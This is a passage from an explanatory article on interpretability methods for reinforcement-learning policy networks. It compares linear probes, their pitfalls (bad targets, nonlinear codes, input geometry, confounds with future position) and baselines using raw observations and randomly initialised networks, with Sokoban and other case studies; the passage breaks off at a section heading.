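# Finding features in reinforcement-learning policy networks: sparse autoencoders and direction targets compared with linear probes

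## What are policy networks, linear probes and features?

In reinforcement learning, a program learns which actions to take from a reward signal, a number that rises when things go well. A policy network is a neural network that takes in an observation and outputs a preference over actions. Programmers don't specify what the network should keep track of. It learns any representation of walls, goals or its own next moves during training, as unlabeled numbers inside the network.

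To find out what those numbers stand for, researchers usually guess some quantities in advance, such as the distance to the goal. For each quantity they train a linear probe, a very simple model that predicts it from the network's internal numbers. Probes take little compute to train, but they can only detect the quantities on the list. One alternative is to keep the probe but change its target from where something will end up to which way it will move. Another is to work without a list and train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns a large dictionary of recurring patterns from the internal numbers alone.

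### A policy network in miniature

Take a grid on which an agent has to walk to a goal square. The observation is four numbers, the agent's column and row followed by the goal's column and row: s = (2, 3, 5, 3). A layer of the network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of constants and replaces every negative result with zero, an operation called ReLU (rectified linear unit):

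h = relu(Ws + b)

The vector h is the layer's activation for this observation, and its entries are the layer's neurons. Suppose training has produced four neurons, which compute how far the goal lies to the right of the agent, to the left, above and below. Here h = (3, 0, 0, 0). An output layer turns h into one score per action. If it uses the four numbers unchanged as the scores for right, left, up and down, the softmax function (exponentiate each score, divide by the total) gives a probability of 0.87 for moving right and 0.04 for each other move.

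Larger networks repeat the step in each layer. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) defines a network in which each layer's activation is the next layer's input, and the policy takes the action with the largest output. Other policies sample an action at random according to the probabilities. The network in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) sampled its actions during training and took the highest-scoring one afterwards.

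### Linear probes and how to score them

For a quantity that varies continuously, the probe's prediction is

ŷ = w·h + b

where w·h multiplies each entry of the activation by a weight and adds up the results. The researcher runs the policy, records h and the true value y at many moments, and chooses w and b to make the squared errors small. Ridge regression, a common choice, minimises Σ(y − w·h − b)² + λ‖w‖². The second term penalises large weights, which helps when h has hundreds of overlapping coordinates and the probe could otherwise fit noise.

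The score comes from data the probe did not train on:

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

where ȳ is the average of y. An R² of 1 is perfect prediction, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. Angles need a small adjustment, because 359° and 1° are neighbours on a circle and far apart as numbers. In *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026), separate probes predict the cosine and the sine.

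In the miniature network, a linear probe for the horizontal offset between agent and goal reaches an R² of 1, since the offset is the first neuron minus the second. An agent in column 2 with the goal in column 5 produces the same h as an agent in column 1 with the goal in column 4, so h does not determine the agent's column. Yet if the agent and goal are each placed in a column uniformly at random, the best linear probe for the agent's column still gets an R² of 0.5, because an agent whose goal lies far to the right is probably near the left edge. A probe can therefore get a middling score for a quantity that the network has discarded, if that quantity correlates with one that the network kept.

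When the target is a class instead of a number, the probe has a weight vector w_k and a bias b_k for each class, and computes the class's score as w_k·h + b_k. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and logistic regression fits the weights so that the true classes get high probability.

Accuracy, the share of correct answers, is a poor score for such a probe when one class dominates. Suppose the probe must predict, for each square of a board, whether a box will next leave it up, down, left or right, or never leave it. The answer for most squares is "never". If that is true of 90% of squares, a probe that ignores the activation and always answers "never" is 90% accurate.

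The F1 score guards against this. For the class "left", precision is the share of the probe's "left" answers that are correct, and recall is the share of true "left" squares that the probe labels "left". F1 is their harmonic mean, 2PR/(P + R), which is low if either one is low. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores of all classes with equal weight. A probe that always answers "never" gets an F1 of 0.95 for that class and 0 for the other four, so its macro F1 is 0.19. Bush and colleagues reported macro F1 because of this imbalance. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) uses another correction, (acc − maj)/(1 − maj), where acc is the probe's accuracy and maj is the accuracy of always naming the most frequent class. This gives the share of the possible improvement over maj that the probe achieves. If maj is 90%, an accuracy of 95% becomes 0.5.

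Researchers keep probes linear so that a good score is easier to interpret. If the probe were a large network, it might compute the answer itself from other information in the activations. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recommend simple probes wherever they suffice.

### Features as activation directions

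Researchers define "feature" in different ways. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) applies the word to any concept or relation in the input that researchers try to measure or manipulate inside a network. Barez and colleagues define it more strictly, as a structure in the activations that both predicts a concept and causally affects it. For policy networks, it is enough to define a feature as a property of the situation, or of the agent's future behaviour, that the activations represent. The definition includes future behaviour because, as Bush and colleagues point out, a property such as "the way a box will next leave this square" depends on how the agent will act as well as on the board. It does not require the policy to use the feature, so that has to be tested separately.

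The linear representation hypothesis is a claim about the form features take. Each feature, on this view, has its own activation direction, a fixed vector φ in the space of activations, and any activation is roughly a weighted sum of such vectors:

h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + …

The number α₁ is the strength of the first feature on the current input. In the miniature network, each activation direction coincides with a single neuron, but in general a direction can point anywhere, so one feature can spread over many neurons.

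One reason to expect this is that a layer begins by multiplying its input by weights, so it can pick up a feature that lies along one activation direction in a single step. The argument is stronger for language models, whose output step is linear, than for policies. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, trained a small transformer (the architecture behind language models) on division modulo 97 and replaced its linear output step with a small nonlinear network. The modified model answered about 95% of test problems correctly, while a linear probe on the same activations managed about 20%. A linear arrangement did appear in some runs from other random starting points, and the probe worked in exactly those runs. Policy networks often end in a nonlinear stage too, so when a linear probe fails on one, the information may still be present in another form.

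Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that small networks can store more features than they have neurons, so a layer with 32 neurons is not necessarily limited to 32 features. They trained a network to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were present most of the time, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two opposing pairs. At 90%, it stored all five, with their activation directions forming a pentagon.

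This packing of more features than coordinates is called superposition, and it causes interference between features. Neighbouring directions in the pentagon are 72° apart, so a feature present at strength 1 also registers as 0.31 on each neighbour. If features seldom occur together, the network can filter out these faint false readings, and the benefit of representing more features outweighs the interference. Adding coordinates makes room for many more features with little interference, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the number of coordinates.

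Superposition makes single neurons respond to several unrelated things, so examining neurons one at a time is not a reliable way to find features. A probe can still find a feature that shares neurons with others if someone thought to label it, while a sparse autoencoder is meant to recover the activation directions without labels. It is not known how much superposition small policy networks contain. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear which of their findings carry over to real networks, and Barez and colleagues note that neurons with mixed responses can also arise when there are enough coordinates for every feature.

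The word "direction" now has two easily confused senses. A direction of movement is up, down, left or right on a board. An activation direction is a vector with as many coordinates as the layer has neurons. Probing for movement involves both. For example, the class of the probe for "this box will go left" is a direction of movement, but the probe's weight vector is an activation direction and does not point left on the board.

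### Sokoban and the DRC agent

Some of the most detailed evidence on small policy networks comes from one family of networks that play the puzzle game Sokoban. The agent moves up, down, left or right around a walled board and has to get every box onto a target square. It pushes a box by walking into it, but it cannot pull a box or push one into a wall or another box, so a careless push into a corner can make the level unsolvable. Sokoban appeals to researchers because a good first move depends on what happens many moves later.

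In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Guez, Mirza and colleagues at DeepMind trained networks on this game by reward alone, without building in the rules or any planning procedure. Each level is a 10 × 10 grid with four boxes. The best network solved 99% of the test levels in the easiest set. It also solved more levels when it had extra time before its first move, which led people to suspect that it plans.

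The architecture is called Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. An LSTM is a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one time step to the next. A ConvLSTM arranges this memory as a grid and updates each square from its neighbourhood, using the same weights everywhere on the board. Later studies mostly use DRC(3,3), which stacks three such layers and runs the stack three times before every move, giving nine layers of computation in sequence.

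Each layer has 32 channels. A channel is one coordinate that has a value at every square. An LSTM keeps both an output and an internal cell state, so each layer has two vectors of 32 numbers per square, and the three layers together have 192 numbers per square. Besides the neighbourhood updates, every layer receives a pooled summary of the whole board at each pass, so the vector at one square can hold information about a distant one.

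After the last pass, the network flattens the top layer's output into one long list and feeds it through 256 more neurons, then uses their outputs to compute the action probabilities and an estimate of future reward. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI trained and released a copy with 1,285,125 parameters (*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, 2024). Judging by the layer sizes, nearly two thirds of these parameters connect the flattened list to the 256 neurons. The recurrent core, where researchers look for features, has only about 446,000.

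The grid layout lets a researcher train one small probe and apply it at every square, rather than train one for the whole board. Each time step then provides 100 examples. Bush and colleagues' smallest probes have 160 weights, 32 for each of five classes. Their agent is a separately trained DRC(3,3) on an 8 × 8 board without the outer ring of walls, and it receives a symbolic code for each square, whereas FAR.AI's network receives coloured pixels. Because of these differences, the two groups' numbers are not directly interchangeable.

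In later work on the FAR.AI network, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) inspected all 96 channels by hand and could describe 75 of them. This bears on superposition because many features, at least in this network, seem to line up with single channels. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) still uses Sokoban as a test bed and applies the same kind of movement probe to newer recurrent networks.

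### Three questions for any method

Anyone who reports a feature in a policy network should answer three questions, whatever method they used. The miniature network shows that these questions are separate.

Is the information there? For the horizontal offset it is, since the probe's R² is 1.

We can't tell from the probe score whether the network learned to represent this offset during training. A linear probe can compute the same offset from the raw observation, with a weight of −1 on the agent's column and +1 on the goal's, so it would score just as well on a network that had learned nothing and only passed its input along.

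Taufeeque and colleagues stressed in 2024 that being able to predict something from a network's activations does not show that the network uses it. To find out, we have to change the activations and watch the behaviour. For example, if we overwrite h = (3, 0, 0, 0) with (0, 3, 0, 0) in the miniature agent, it steps left with probability 0.87, even though its goal is still three squares to the right.

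## What can a probe miss when its targets are fixed in advance?

A low score from a linear probe doesn't show that the network lacks the target quantity. If a probe for the distance to the goal gets an R² near zero, the result shows only that one weighted sum, computed from one layer at certain moments, predicts the distance poorly. The network may still represent the distance in a form that no weighted sum recovers, or it may represent some other quantity that serves the policy just as well. Positive results are also limited in scope. According to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, a claim that a network represents a feature linearly is well defined only for a named model, location, feature definition and dataset.

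### Quantities that nobody listed

The miniature network encodes only the offset between agent and goal, yet a linear probe for the agent's column or the goal's column gets a middling score. A researcher who probed only for the two columns would probably conclude that the network roughly encodes both positions. A probe for the offset would correct this mistake, but the researcher would have to think of the offset before training one.

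A real case comes from FAR.AI's Sokoban network. At the start of a level the agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although every step costs 0.1 of reward. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that this "pacing" buys the network time to compute. When they made it wait six steps before its first move, about 75% of the early cycles disappeared. They then looked for a representation of pacing, using a probe whose label is 1 whenever the agent is in a cycle. It reached an F1 of 31.0%, against 12.8% for a probe that always answers 1, and they took this as a sign that the network does not represent whether it is in a cycle. (The 12.8% implies that only about 7% of the labels were 1.)

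The choice of label weakens that conclusion. The paper defines a cycle as a walk that starts and ends at the same state, so the label for the first step depends on whether the agent will come back. A network could walk around whenever its plan is poor without representing whether it will return. The paper's measurements fit this account. On hard levels, a probe for future box movements had an F1 of 51% at the start of cycles, against 68% at matching time steps outside cycles. The probe targets did not include whether the plan was ready, although that would have been a natural choice.

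A probe can also miss what happens during steps left out of its data. Taufeeque and colleagues dropped the first five steps of every episode from the probe's data because the plan is still forming then. Most of the cycles they recorded on medium-difficulty levels begin within those five steps, so the probe had little chance to learn from the period when pacing is most common.

### Too small a window, or the wrong moment

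Taufeeque and colleagues also trained probes to predict the Sokoban network's value, its estimate of future reward, from the recurrent core. They wanted to find out whether the network assigns values to alternative plans, which would be a sign of search. Depending on the layer, R² was between 97.7% and 99.7% when the input covered the whole board (6,400 numbers per layer), and between 41.0% and 79.2% when it covered a single square.

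To find out where the difference came from, they averaged each coordinate over the board and trained the probe on those averages. R² was still 95.2% to 99.5%, so the probe needed almost no information about where things were on the board. They think the probe is probably counting the squares the agent will step on, a count that almost fully determines the value.

Suppose one channel is 1 on every square of the agent's future route and 0 elsewhere. If the route covers 12 of the 100 squares, the channel's average is 0.12, and a weight of −10 turns that into −1.2, the penalty for 12 steps. On any one square, the channel only shows whether the route passes there. The whole-board probe can therefore score almost perfectly even if no channel in the core stores the value, because the probe's own sum can produce it. Someone who had run only that probe would have reported a representation of value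 and missed the simpler feature, the route. Taufeeque and colleagues also looked for values of different plans in the single-square probes and found no such pattern.

When activations are recorded can matter as much as which region they come from. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had the language model GPT-OSS-20B move through grids drawn as text, reasoning in words before it acted. A nonlinear probe that reconstructed the grid from the model's activations was 75% accurate just before the reasoning and 60% just after it. Arghal and colleagues suggest that information about the next action replaces the broader map. A recurrent policy could change what it represents between steps in the same way, though this evidence comes from a language model rather than a small policy network.

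### The right quantity in the wrong coordinates

Take an agent that can face any heading θ, with every angle between −π and π equally likely. Its network stores the heading in two neurons:

h = (cos θ, sin θ)

This loses nothing, since a standard function, the two-argument arctangent, recovers θ exactly. Now train a linear probe for θ itself:

θ̂ = a cos θ + b sin θ + c

By symmetry, θ has an average of 0 and no correlation with cos θ, so the best a and c are both 0. Three averages over the circle give the rest:

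E[θ²] = π²/3, E[sin² θ] = 1/2, E[θ sin θ] = 1

Least squares sets b = E[θ sin θ] / E[sin² θ] = 2. The predictions 2 sin θ have a variance of 4 × 1/2 = 2, out of a total variance of π²/3, so

R² = 2 / (π²/3) = 6/π² ≈ 0.61

Probes for cos θ and sin θ reach an R² of 1 because each target is the activation of one neuron. The R² of 0.61 for θ itself is due entirely to the choice of target and doesn't mean that the network represents direction only roughly. At a heading of 170°, the best probe for θ predicts about 20°, the same as at 10°. Cutting the circle at a different angle moves the errors to other headings but leaves R² unchanged.

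Engineers sometimes build this code into a system. *RingNav* (2026) describes a navigation system whose only lasting memory of its heading is this pair of numbers, which it rotates by each estimated turn. There is weak evidence that trained agents learn something similar. Li and Liu (2025), in *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments*, used reward to train a recurrent agent on 10 × 10 mazes, of which it saw only 3 × 3 squares at a time. When they projected its hidden states onto the two or three dimensions of greatest variation, the states often formed a ring ordered by direction of travel. But the ring may not reflect a heading code, because they sampled states while the agent repeated closed loops, to get clean data, and any repeating sequence of states traces a closed curve.

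Cosine and sine targets also miss some circular codes. A neuron that stores cos 2θ is high for east and west and low for north and south, which may be all an agent in a corridor needs. Linear probes for cos θ and sin θ get an R² of 0 from that neuron because it is uncorrelated with both. *Investigating Navigation Strategies in the Morris Water Maze through Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) acknowledges a similar gap in its own measure of direction coding, which averages the headings at which a neuron is active as vectors, so east and west cancel.

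Category labels can go wrong in the same way. In a network trained on the board game Othello, linear probes for "black" and "white" pieces were 62–75% accurate, while probes for "mine" and "yours" reached 99%, according to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*.

### Nonlinear codes and nonlinear probes

A linear probe can fail even when its target is the right one, because some targets cannot be written as a weighted sum of activations. Suppose a wall divides the board. One neuron's activation, a, is +1 if the agent is on the left and −1 if it is on the right, and a second neuron's activation, b, encodes the goal's side in the same way. The agent and the goal are on the same side exactly when ab = 1. If all four combinations of a and b are equally common, ab is uncorrelated with either one, so a linear probe does no better than chance.

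Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, ran an abstract version of this test. They embedded two random signs in a 64-dimensional space and trained probes to detect whether the signs matched. A linear probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.501, where chance is 0.5. A quadratic probe, which can also use products of pairs of coordinates, scored 1.000.

Whether the network in the wall example represents "same side" is debatable. It represents both inputs to that feature but may never combine them; the quadratic probe multiplied them itself. A flexible probe can therefore report a feature that only the probe computes. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) relies mainly on linear probes because of this risk. However, a linear probe can miss a feature that the network does compute.

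Arghal and colleagues compared how well a linear probe and a two-layer neural network could recover the map of a grid from a language model's activations. Each probe received the activation together with the x and y coordinates of one square, and had to classify that square as agent, goal, wall, open or padding. On 11 × 11 grids, the linear probe was 39.1% accurate and the neural network 75.7%. They concluded that the language model seems to encode the grid nonlinearly.

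The design does not support that conclusion. The linear probe's score for "agent" has the form

w·h + ux + vy + c

A change in the activation h raises or lowers this score by the same amount on every square. Even if h contained the agent's column as a plain number, the probe could not use it to pick out the matching square, because that requires comparing the column with x. A large gap between the linear and nonlinear probes could therefore appear even if h encoded the agent's position linearly. Separate linear probes for the agent's row and column would have been a fairer test. The gap disappears for the distance to the goal, which involves no coordinates. The linear probe's R² was 0.42 before the reasoning and 0.47 after it, compared with 0.40 and 0.36 for the nonlinear probe. The nonlinear probe did have slightly smaller average errors.

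The gains from this extra flexibility varied in other studies. *Refit the Probe* (2026) reports gains of at most 0.75 percentage points on two symbolic tasks, parity and bracket matching. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Rodrigues and Kang (2026) studied a network with 27 million parameters and two recurrent states, trained on solved puzzles rather than by reward. Nonlinear probes outperformed linear ones by less than one point on average for Sudoku, but by up to 17.4 points for mazes. The paper attributes the largest gains to one target, whether the network's predicted path connects start and goal. This explanation cannot be right for the final step, where the linear probe already reaches at least 92.3% on this target, so a nonlinear probe could gain at most 7.7 points.

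To check whether a flexible probe computes the answer itself, researchers have trained the same probe on arbitrary labels and counted only the margin by which it scores higher on the real ones. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) applies this control to language models and finds that in 5 of 72 combinations of task and model, only a nonlinear probe recovers the answer. The control catches a probe that memorises but misses one that performs an easy, systematic computation, such as multiplying a by b, because that probe would fail on arbitrary labels and still succeed on "same side".

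Another check varies the size of the probe. When Arghal and colleagues decoded the agent's next ten moves, a two-layer probe did better than a four-layer one on activations recorded after the reasoning. They argue that larger probes would have done better consistently if the probe were solving the maze itself. But they had only 3,000 training trajectories, so a larger probe may have overfitted.

### Restricting probes by affine invariance

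Lee and Kondor propose choosing nonlinear probes from affine-invariant families. In such a family, every probe has a counterpart that gives the same answers after an invertible affine change of coordinates. They consider two networks that give identical output scores on every input. If both end in a linear output step and neither has redundant dimensions there, an affine map h′ = Ah + b, with A invertible, converts one network's final activations into the other's. The two sets of activations carry the same information, so a probe family should be able to give the same answers from either.

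They also require the family to be simple, meaning a linear space with a finite number of dimensions. They prove that, apart from the family containing only the zero function, the only families that meet both conditions are the polynomials up to some fixed degree. Degree 1 gives linear probes, and degree 2 adds squares and pairwise products of the inputs.

Full polynomial probes grow quickly. With n coordinates, a single-output probe of degree 2 has (n + 2)(n + 1)/2 coefficients. For the 192 numbers at one Sokoban square that is 18,721, compared with 193 for a linear probe. For one layer of the whole board it is about 20 million. Lee and Kondor therefore also use a compact version, which adds a product of two linear readouts to an ordinary linear probe:

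f(h) = α(v₁·h + b₁)(v₂·h + b₂) + w·h + c

The compact form was tested on whether a subject and verb agree in number, using scores from linear probes on three small language models. Linear probes had an AUROC (the probability of ranking a random positive example above a random negative one) of 0.73–0.76, compared with 0.82–0.87 for full quadratic probes and 0.90–0.96 for compact probes. The full quadratic probes fitted their training data almost perfectly but generalised less well than the compact ones.

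The proposal replaces an arbitrary choice of probe with a short series of probes of increasing degree, but its justification is narrower than the theorem might suggest. Only the simplicity requirement excludes ordinary neural-network probes, because a two-layer probe of fixed size also survives an affine change of coordinates by absorbing the change in its first layer. The symmetry is exact only at the final output step, as Lee and Kondor acknowledge, but researchers usually probe the Sokoban network in its recurrent core, well before that step. A degree-2 probe can still compute "same side" from two separate facts, so the rule limits what a probe can compute without showing which computations the network itself performs.

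Nor does a higher degree make up for a badly chosen target. For the heading stored as cosine and sine, the best polynomial probe of degree d has

R² = (6/π²)(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/d²)

This is 0.76 at degree 2 and only 0.94 at degree 10. Replacing the target θ with its cosine and sine gives 1 at degree 1.

### Accurate probes that disagree about the direction

A probe can also predict its target well without showing where the network represents it. Rodrigues and Kang trained each of their maze probes five times on the same network, with different random seeds and different divisions of the mazes into training and test sets. They compared the resulting weight vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. In one of the network's two recurrent states, probes for five targets, among them junctions, dead ends and squares near the goal, were 77.8–84.9%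 accurate, but the cosine similarity between runs for the same target was only 0.02 to 0.19. Random directions in that space typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.035 in absolute value. Probes for walls, free squares and the best path were far more consistent, at 0.76 to 0.79.

A probe's weights can differ from the direction in which a signal changes the activations. One possible reason is redundancy. If two neurons carry nearly the same signal, a probe can read either one or any mixture of them, depending on chance variation in the sample. Another possible reason is noise. Suppose the first neuron holds s + n, a signal plus noise, and the second holds only the noise n. The best probe for s subtracts the second neuron from the first, so its weight vector is (1, −1), which gives the second neuron a large weight even though that neuron contains nothing about s. A change in s moves the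 activation along (1, 0).

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) measures this effect in two language models by comparing probe weights with a simpler vector, the difference between the average activations of the two classes. Across five fits of each probe, the least similar pair of weight vectors had a median cosine similarity of 0.82 in one model and 0.84 in the other. For the difference vectors, the median was 0.99 in both models.

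## How can a probe succeed on information the network was simply given?

If we replace the miniature network's trained weights with random numbers, the agent moves haphazardly, yet a linear probe on the network's activations can still recover the agent's column. The column was one of the four numbers in the observation, and random weights mix those numbers without erasing them. Structure already present in the observation is called input geometry, and it can give a probe a high score even on a network that has learned nothing.

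Probes for future positions have a related weakness. A future position is the present position plus a displacement, so a network that only passes on the present position can appear to represent the future one.

### Why coordinates survive random layers

Before the ReLU, a layer with four neurons turns the observation s into z = Ws + b. These are four equations in four unknowns, and with random weights they almost always have exactly one solution, s = W⁻¹(z − b). So each coordinate of s is a weighted sum of the entries of z plus a constant, which is the form of a linear probe.

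The ReLU loses some of this information by turning negative entries into zeros, but extra neurons can restore it. If one neuron has weights w and another has weights −w, with no added constants, then

relu(w·s) − relu(−w·s) = w·s

With hundreds of neurons and only four inputs, a probe can usually find a combination of neurons that closely approximates an opposite pair, even though random weights do not come in exact opposite pairs.

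A random, untrained layer can even make a target easier for a linear probe to read than it is in the observation. Let x be the horizontal offset from agent to goal, so the horizontal distance is |x|. If the agent's and goal's columns are independent and uniform, mirror symmetry makes the distance uncorrelated with either column, and a linear probe on the observation gets an R² of 0. But |x| = relu(x) + relu(−x), and a linear probe on a wide random ReLU layer can combine the layer's units to approximate this sum, so it can score well on distance.

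Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*, measured how much information a random network passes on by training linear classifiers on the outputs of a convolutional network with random weights. The classifiers predicted quantities such as the ball's position or the score. Their average F1 for the game Breakout was 0.51, against 0.17 for always guessing the most common value. For Freeway it was 0.50 against 0.01. A network trained to compress and rebuild the game's frames scored only 0.01 on Freeway, so training can also discard input geometry.

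*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) used linear probes to classify each square of an Othello board as black, white or empty from the activations of a network given the game's moves. Always answering "empty" would be wrong 47% of the time, but probes on a network with random weights were wrong 26.7% of the time after the first layer and 28.9% after the eighth. Li and colleagues did not find this surprising, since even a random network preserves some information about the moves, and whether a square is occupied is a linear function of those moves. Training the network on randomly generated legal games lowered the error by only 5 to 7 percentage points, to between 20.4% and 23.1%.

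With nonlinear probes, the random network's error stayed near 26%, while the trained network's fell as low as 1.7%. Li and colleagues concluded that the board had no simple linear representation. The later success of linear probes with "mine" and "yours" labels showed that the original labels were the problem. A small margin over an untrained network can therefore mean that the researcher chose the wrong labels.

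### When the endpoint is mostly the starting point

Let p be the agent's present column, d its displacement over the next few steps and e the column where it ends up:

e = p + d

Suppose p and d are independent, with Var(p) = 9 and Var(d) = 1, so Var(e) = 10. The best linear prediction of e from p has a slope of Cov(p, e)/Var(p) = 9/9 = 1. Its error is the variation in d, which has a variance of 1:

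R² = 1 − 1/10 = 0.9

When the target is the displacement, the best slope is 0 because Cov(p, d) = 0, so R² is also 0. If a network contains the present column and nothing about the future, a probe on it therefore gets an R² of 0.9 when predicting where the agent will be, but 0 when predicting how far and in which direction it will move.

The same arithmetic gives the scores for other contents of the activations:

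| Information in the activations | R² for endpoint | R² for displacement |
|---|---|---|
| Present position only | 0.90 | 0 |
| Present position and half the variance of the displacement | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Displacement only | 0.10 | 1 |
| Present position and displacement | 1 | 1 |

Substantial information about movement raises the endpoint score by only 0.05, an increase that is easy to overlook. A network that encodes the upcoming movement perfectly but no longer encodes the current position has an endpoint score of 0.10, so a researcher who probed only for endpoints might conclude that it does not look ahead.

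The size of the confound depends on how far ahead the probe predicts. If the agent moves one column left or right at random each step, its displacement after k steps has a variance of k, and present position alone gives R² = 9/(9 + k) for the endpoint. This is 0.9 for one step, 0.5 for nine and 0.25 for 27. The endpoint score would therefore fall with distance into the future even if the network had no plan, so a falling score does not show that a plan becomes vaguer.

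The derivation assumes that position and displacement are independent. This is often false on a bounded board, where an agent at the left edge cannot move left. Suppose the agent always reaches a goal whose column, e, is independent of its starting column, p, and both have a variance of 9. The starting column then gives an R² of 0 for the endpoint. But the displacement, e − p, has a variance of 18 and a covariance of −9 with p, so the starting column explains 81/(9 × 18) = 0.5 of the variance in displacement. In this case, probing for movement instead of endpoints, as the first calculation suggests, would introduce the confound.

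Velocity raises a similar problem because the current velocity already largely predicts the next-step velocity. *DeRep* (2026), a study of visual navigation in cluttered environments, therefore avoids next-step velocity as a target. Its probes instead predict an expert's displacement from the current position at each of the next 16 steps. The probes also receive the current velocity and the offset to the goal, so their scores are useful for comparing visual representations but do not measure what any one contributes by itself.

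A visible goal makes the confound more severe. If the agent reliably reaches the goal, its final position is simply the goal square. Many grid observations include a channel x that is 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else, and the goal's column is then

Σ c · x(r, c)

summed over all rows r and columns c. This is a weighted sum of the observation, so a linear probe can predict the end of the episode with an R² of 1 before any layer has computed a route.

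### Probing the observation

The raw-observation baseline is the same probe trained on the observation instead of the activations. If it scores as well as the activation probe, the activation probe's score is no evidence that the network computed the target. If it scores much worse, the network has made the target easier to read, though the distance example shows that random layers can do this too.

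A probe on the network's activations and its baseline need comparable inputs. Bush and colleagues trained their baseline probes on the symbolic Sokoban board, which describes each square with seven numbers. A one-square baseline probe has no information about nearby walls and boxes, whereas the network's activation at that square can contain information from the whole board. Some of the gap therefore comes from the baseline's narrower view. When Bush and colleagues widened both probes to a 3 × 3 patch, the baseline improved markedly and the agent's probes hardly changed. The agent's probes remained far ahead, but the margin depends on patch size. A baseline with access to all 448 numbers on the board would be a stricter test.

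A network without memory computes its activations from the current observation, so they cannot contain information that the observation lacks. A sufficiently powerful probe on the observation would therefore always match one on the activations. Comparing the activations with a baseline on the whole observation shows only how easily one type of probe can read the target from each. For a network with memory, the baseline should also include past observations. Otherwise, information the network only stored from earlier observations may look like something it computed.

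*Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* applies linear probes to a network with about 5 million parameters that plays Craftax, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. The probes accurately predicted which item the agent would gather or craft next, which achievement it would complete and which square it would interact with. Baseline probes on the raw observation were also highly accurate, because the agent's surroundings and inventory often make the best next action obvious. The probes' accuracy was therefore not evidence that the network had computed this information itself. Adding the probes' weight vectors to the activations also failed to make the agent pursue other goals.

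The post concludes that the agent does not represent explicit goals. The matching baseline does not show this, because a network may copy or recompute something that is also easy to read from the input. The failed intervention is better evidence but still weak. It added the probe's weights to the activations, and these may have been the wrong vectors to add, because a probe's weights can differ from the direction in which a signal changes the activations.

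### Probing networks with random weights

An untrained-network baseline keeps the architecture but randomises the weights. Unlike the raw-observation baseline, it accounts for how random layers transform the input, including nonlinear changes that let a probe decode distances.

*Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (A S, Ranasinghe and Tam, 2025) compared linear probes on a trained policy network and a randomly initialised copy. The network builds molecules step by step and is rewarded for drug-likeness, a standard score computed from a molecule's properties. The probes used 256 activations to predict eleven properties, including size, polarity and drug-likeness itself. For drug-likeness, R² was 0.586 on the trained network and 0.581 on the random copy. The trained network's advantage was at most 0.036 on any property, and the random copy did slightly better on molecular size.

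Training had changed the policy, since only the trained network could produce high-reward molecules. The probes measured properties that follow from the molecule's structure, which both networks received as input. A S and colleagues conclude that this family of probes cannot detect what training accomplished. They tested only one random initialisation, but testing another would probably not make the difference of 0.005 important.

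The result is very different for Leela, a strong chess network. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) trained probes to predict the destination square of the third move in the best line, which is the player's next move after the opponent's reply. Accuracy was 92% on the trained network and 15% on a randomly initialised copy. The dataset contained only puzzles that Leela solves and that have a single best line, so the 92% figure does not describe its play in general. But the input and the probe cannot explain the 77-point gap, because the random copy received the same positions.

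One random copy gives no sense of how much scores vary between initialisations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes a significance test for this purpose. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found apparently responsive brain regions because the standard analysis did not correct for the number of comparisons. In the proposed test, the researcher re-initialises the network B times, trains the same probe on each copy and computes

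p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the trained one) / (B + 1)

If none of 100 random networks matches the trained one, p is 1/101, or about 0.01. With only one random network, p can't be lower than 0.5, however large the gap.

The study ran the test on language models, with 100 random networks for each task. Probes for whether a film review was positive or negative did better than random guessing at every layer of the language model BERT, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on re-initialised copies at any layer. Their advantage over the copies grew in later layers, so the test may have missed a real effect at this sample size (1,000 sentences).

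In a spatial task, linear probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the language model Pythia-160M's activations on their names. Here the random copies kept the trained word embeddings, the vectors that the model assigns to words before its first layer, and only the later layers had random weights. The probes reached an R² of about 0.45 on the embeddings and about 0.38 after all the random layers. The trained model's final layers scored about 25 standard deviations higher than the random copies, but the gap is that large because the random copies varied so little, and the study calls the improvement slight. Much of the location information was already in the embeddings, and the trained layers added to it.

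Whatever the test leaves unrandomised counts as given. The random copies kept the embeddings, so the test measured only what the later layers contributed. Someone studying a Sokoban network could keep its trained encoder, which processes the observation first, and randomise the recurrent core to test whether the core adds anything. Randomising the whole network would instead test whether training adds anything.

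### Shuffled labels and control labels

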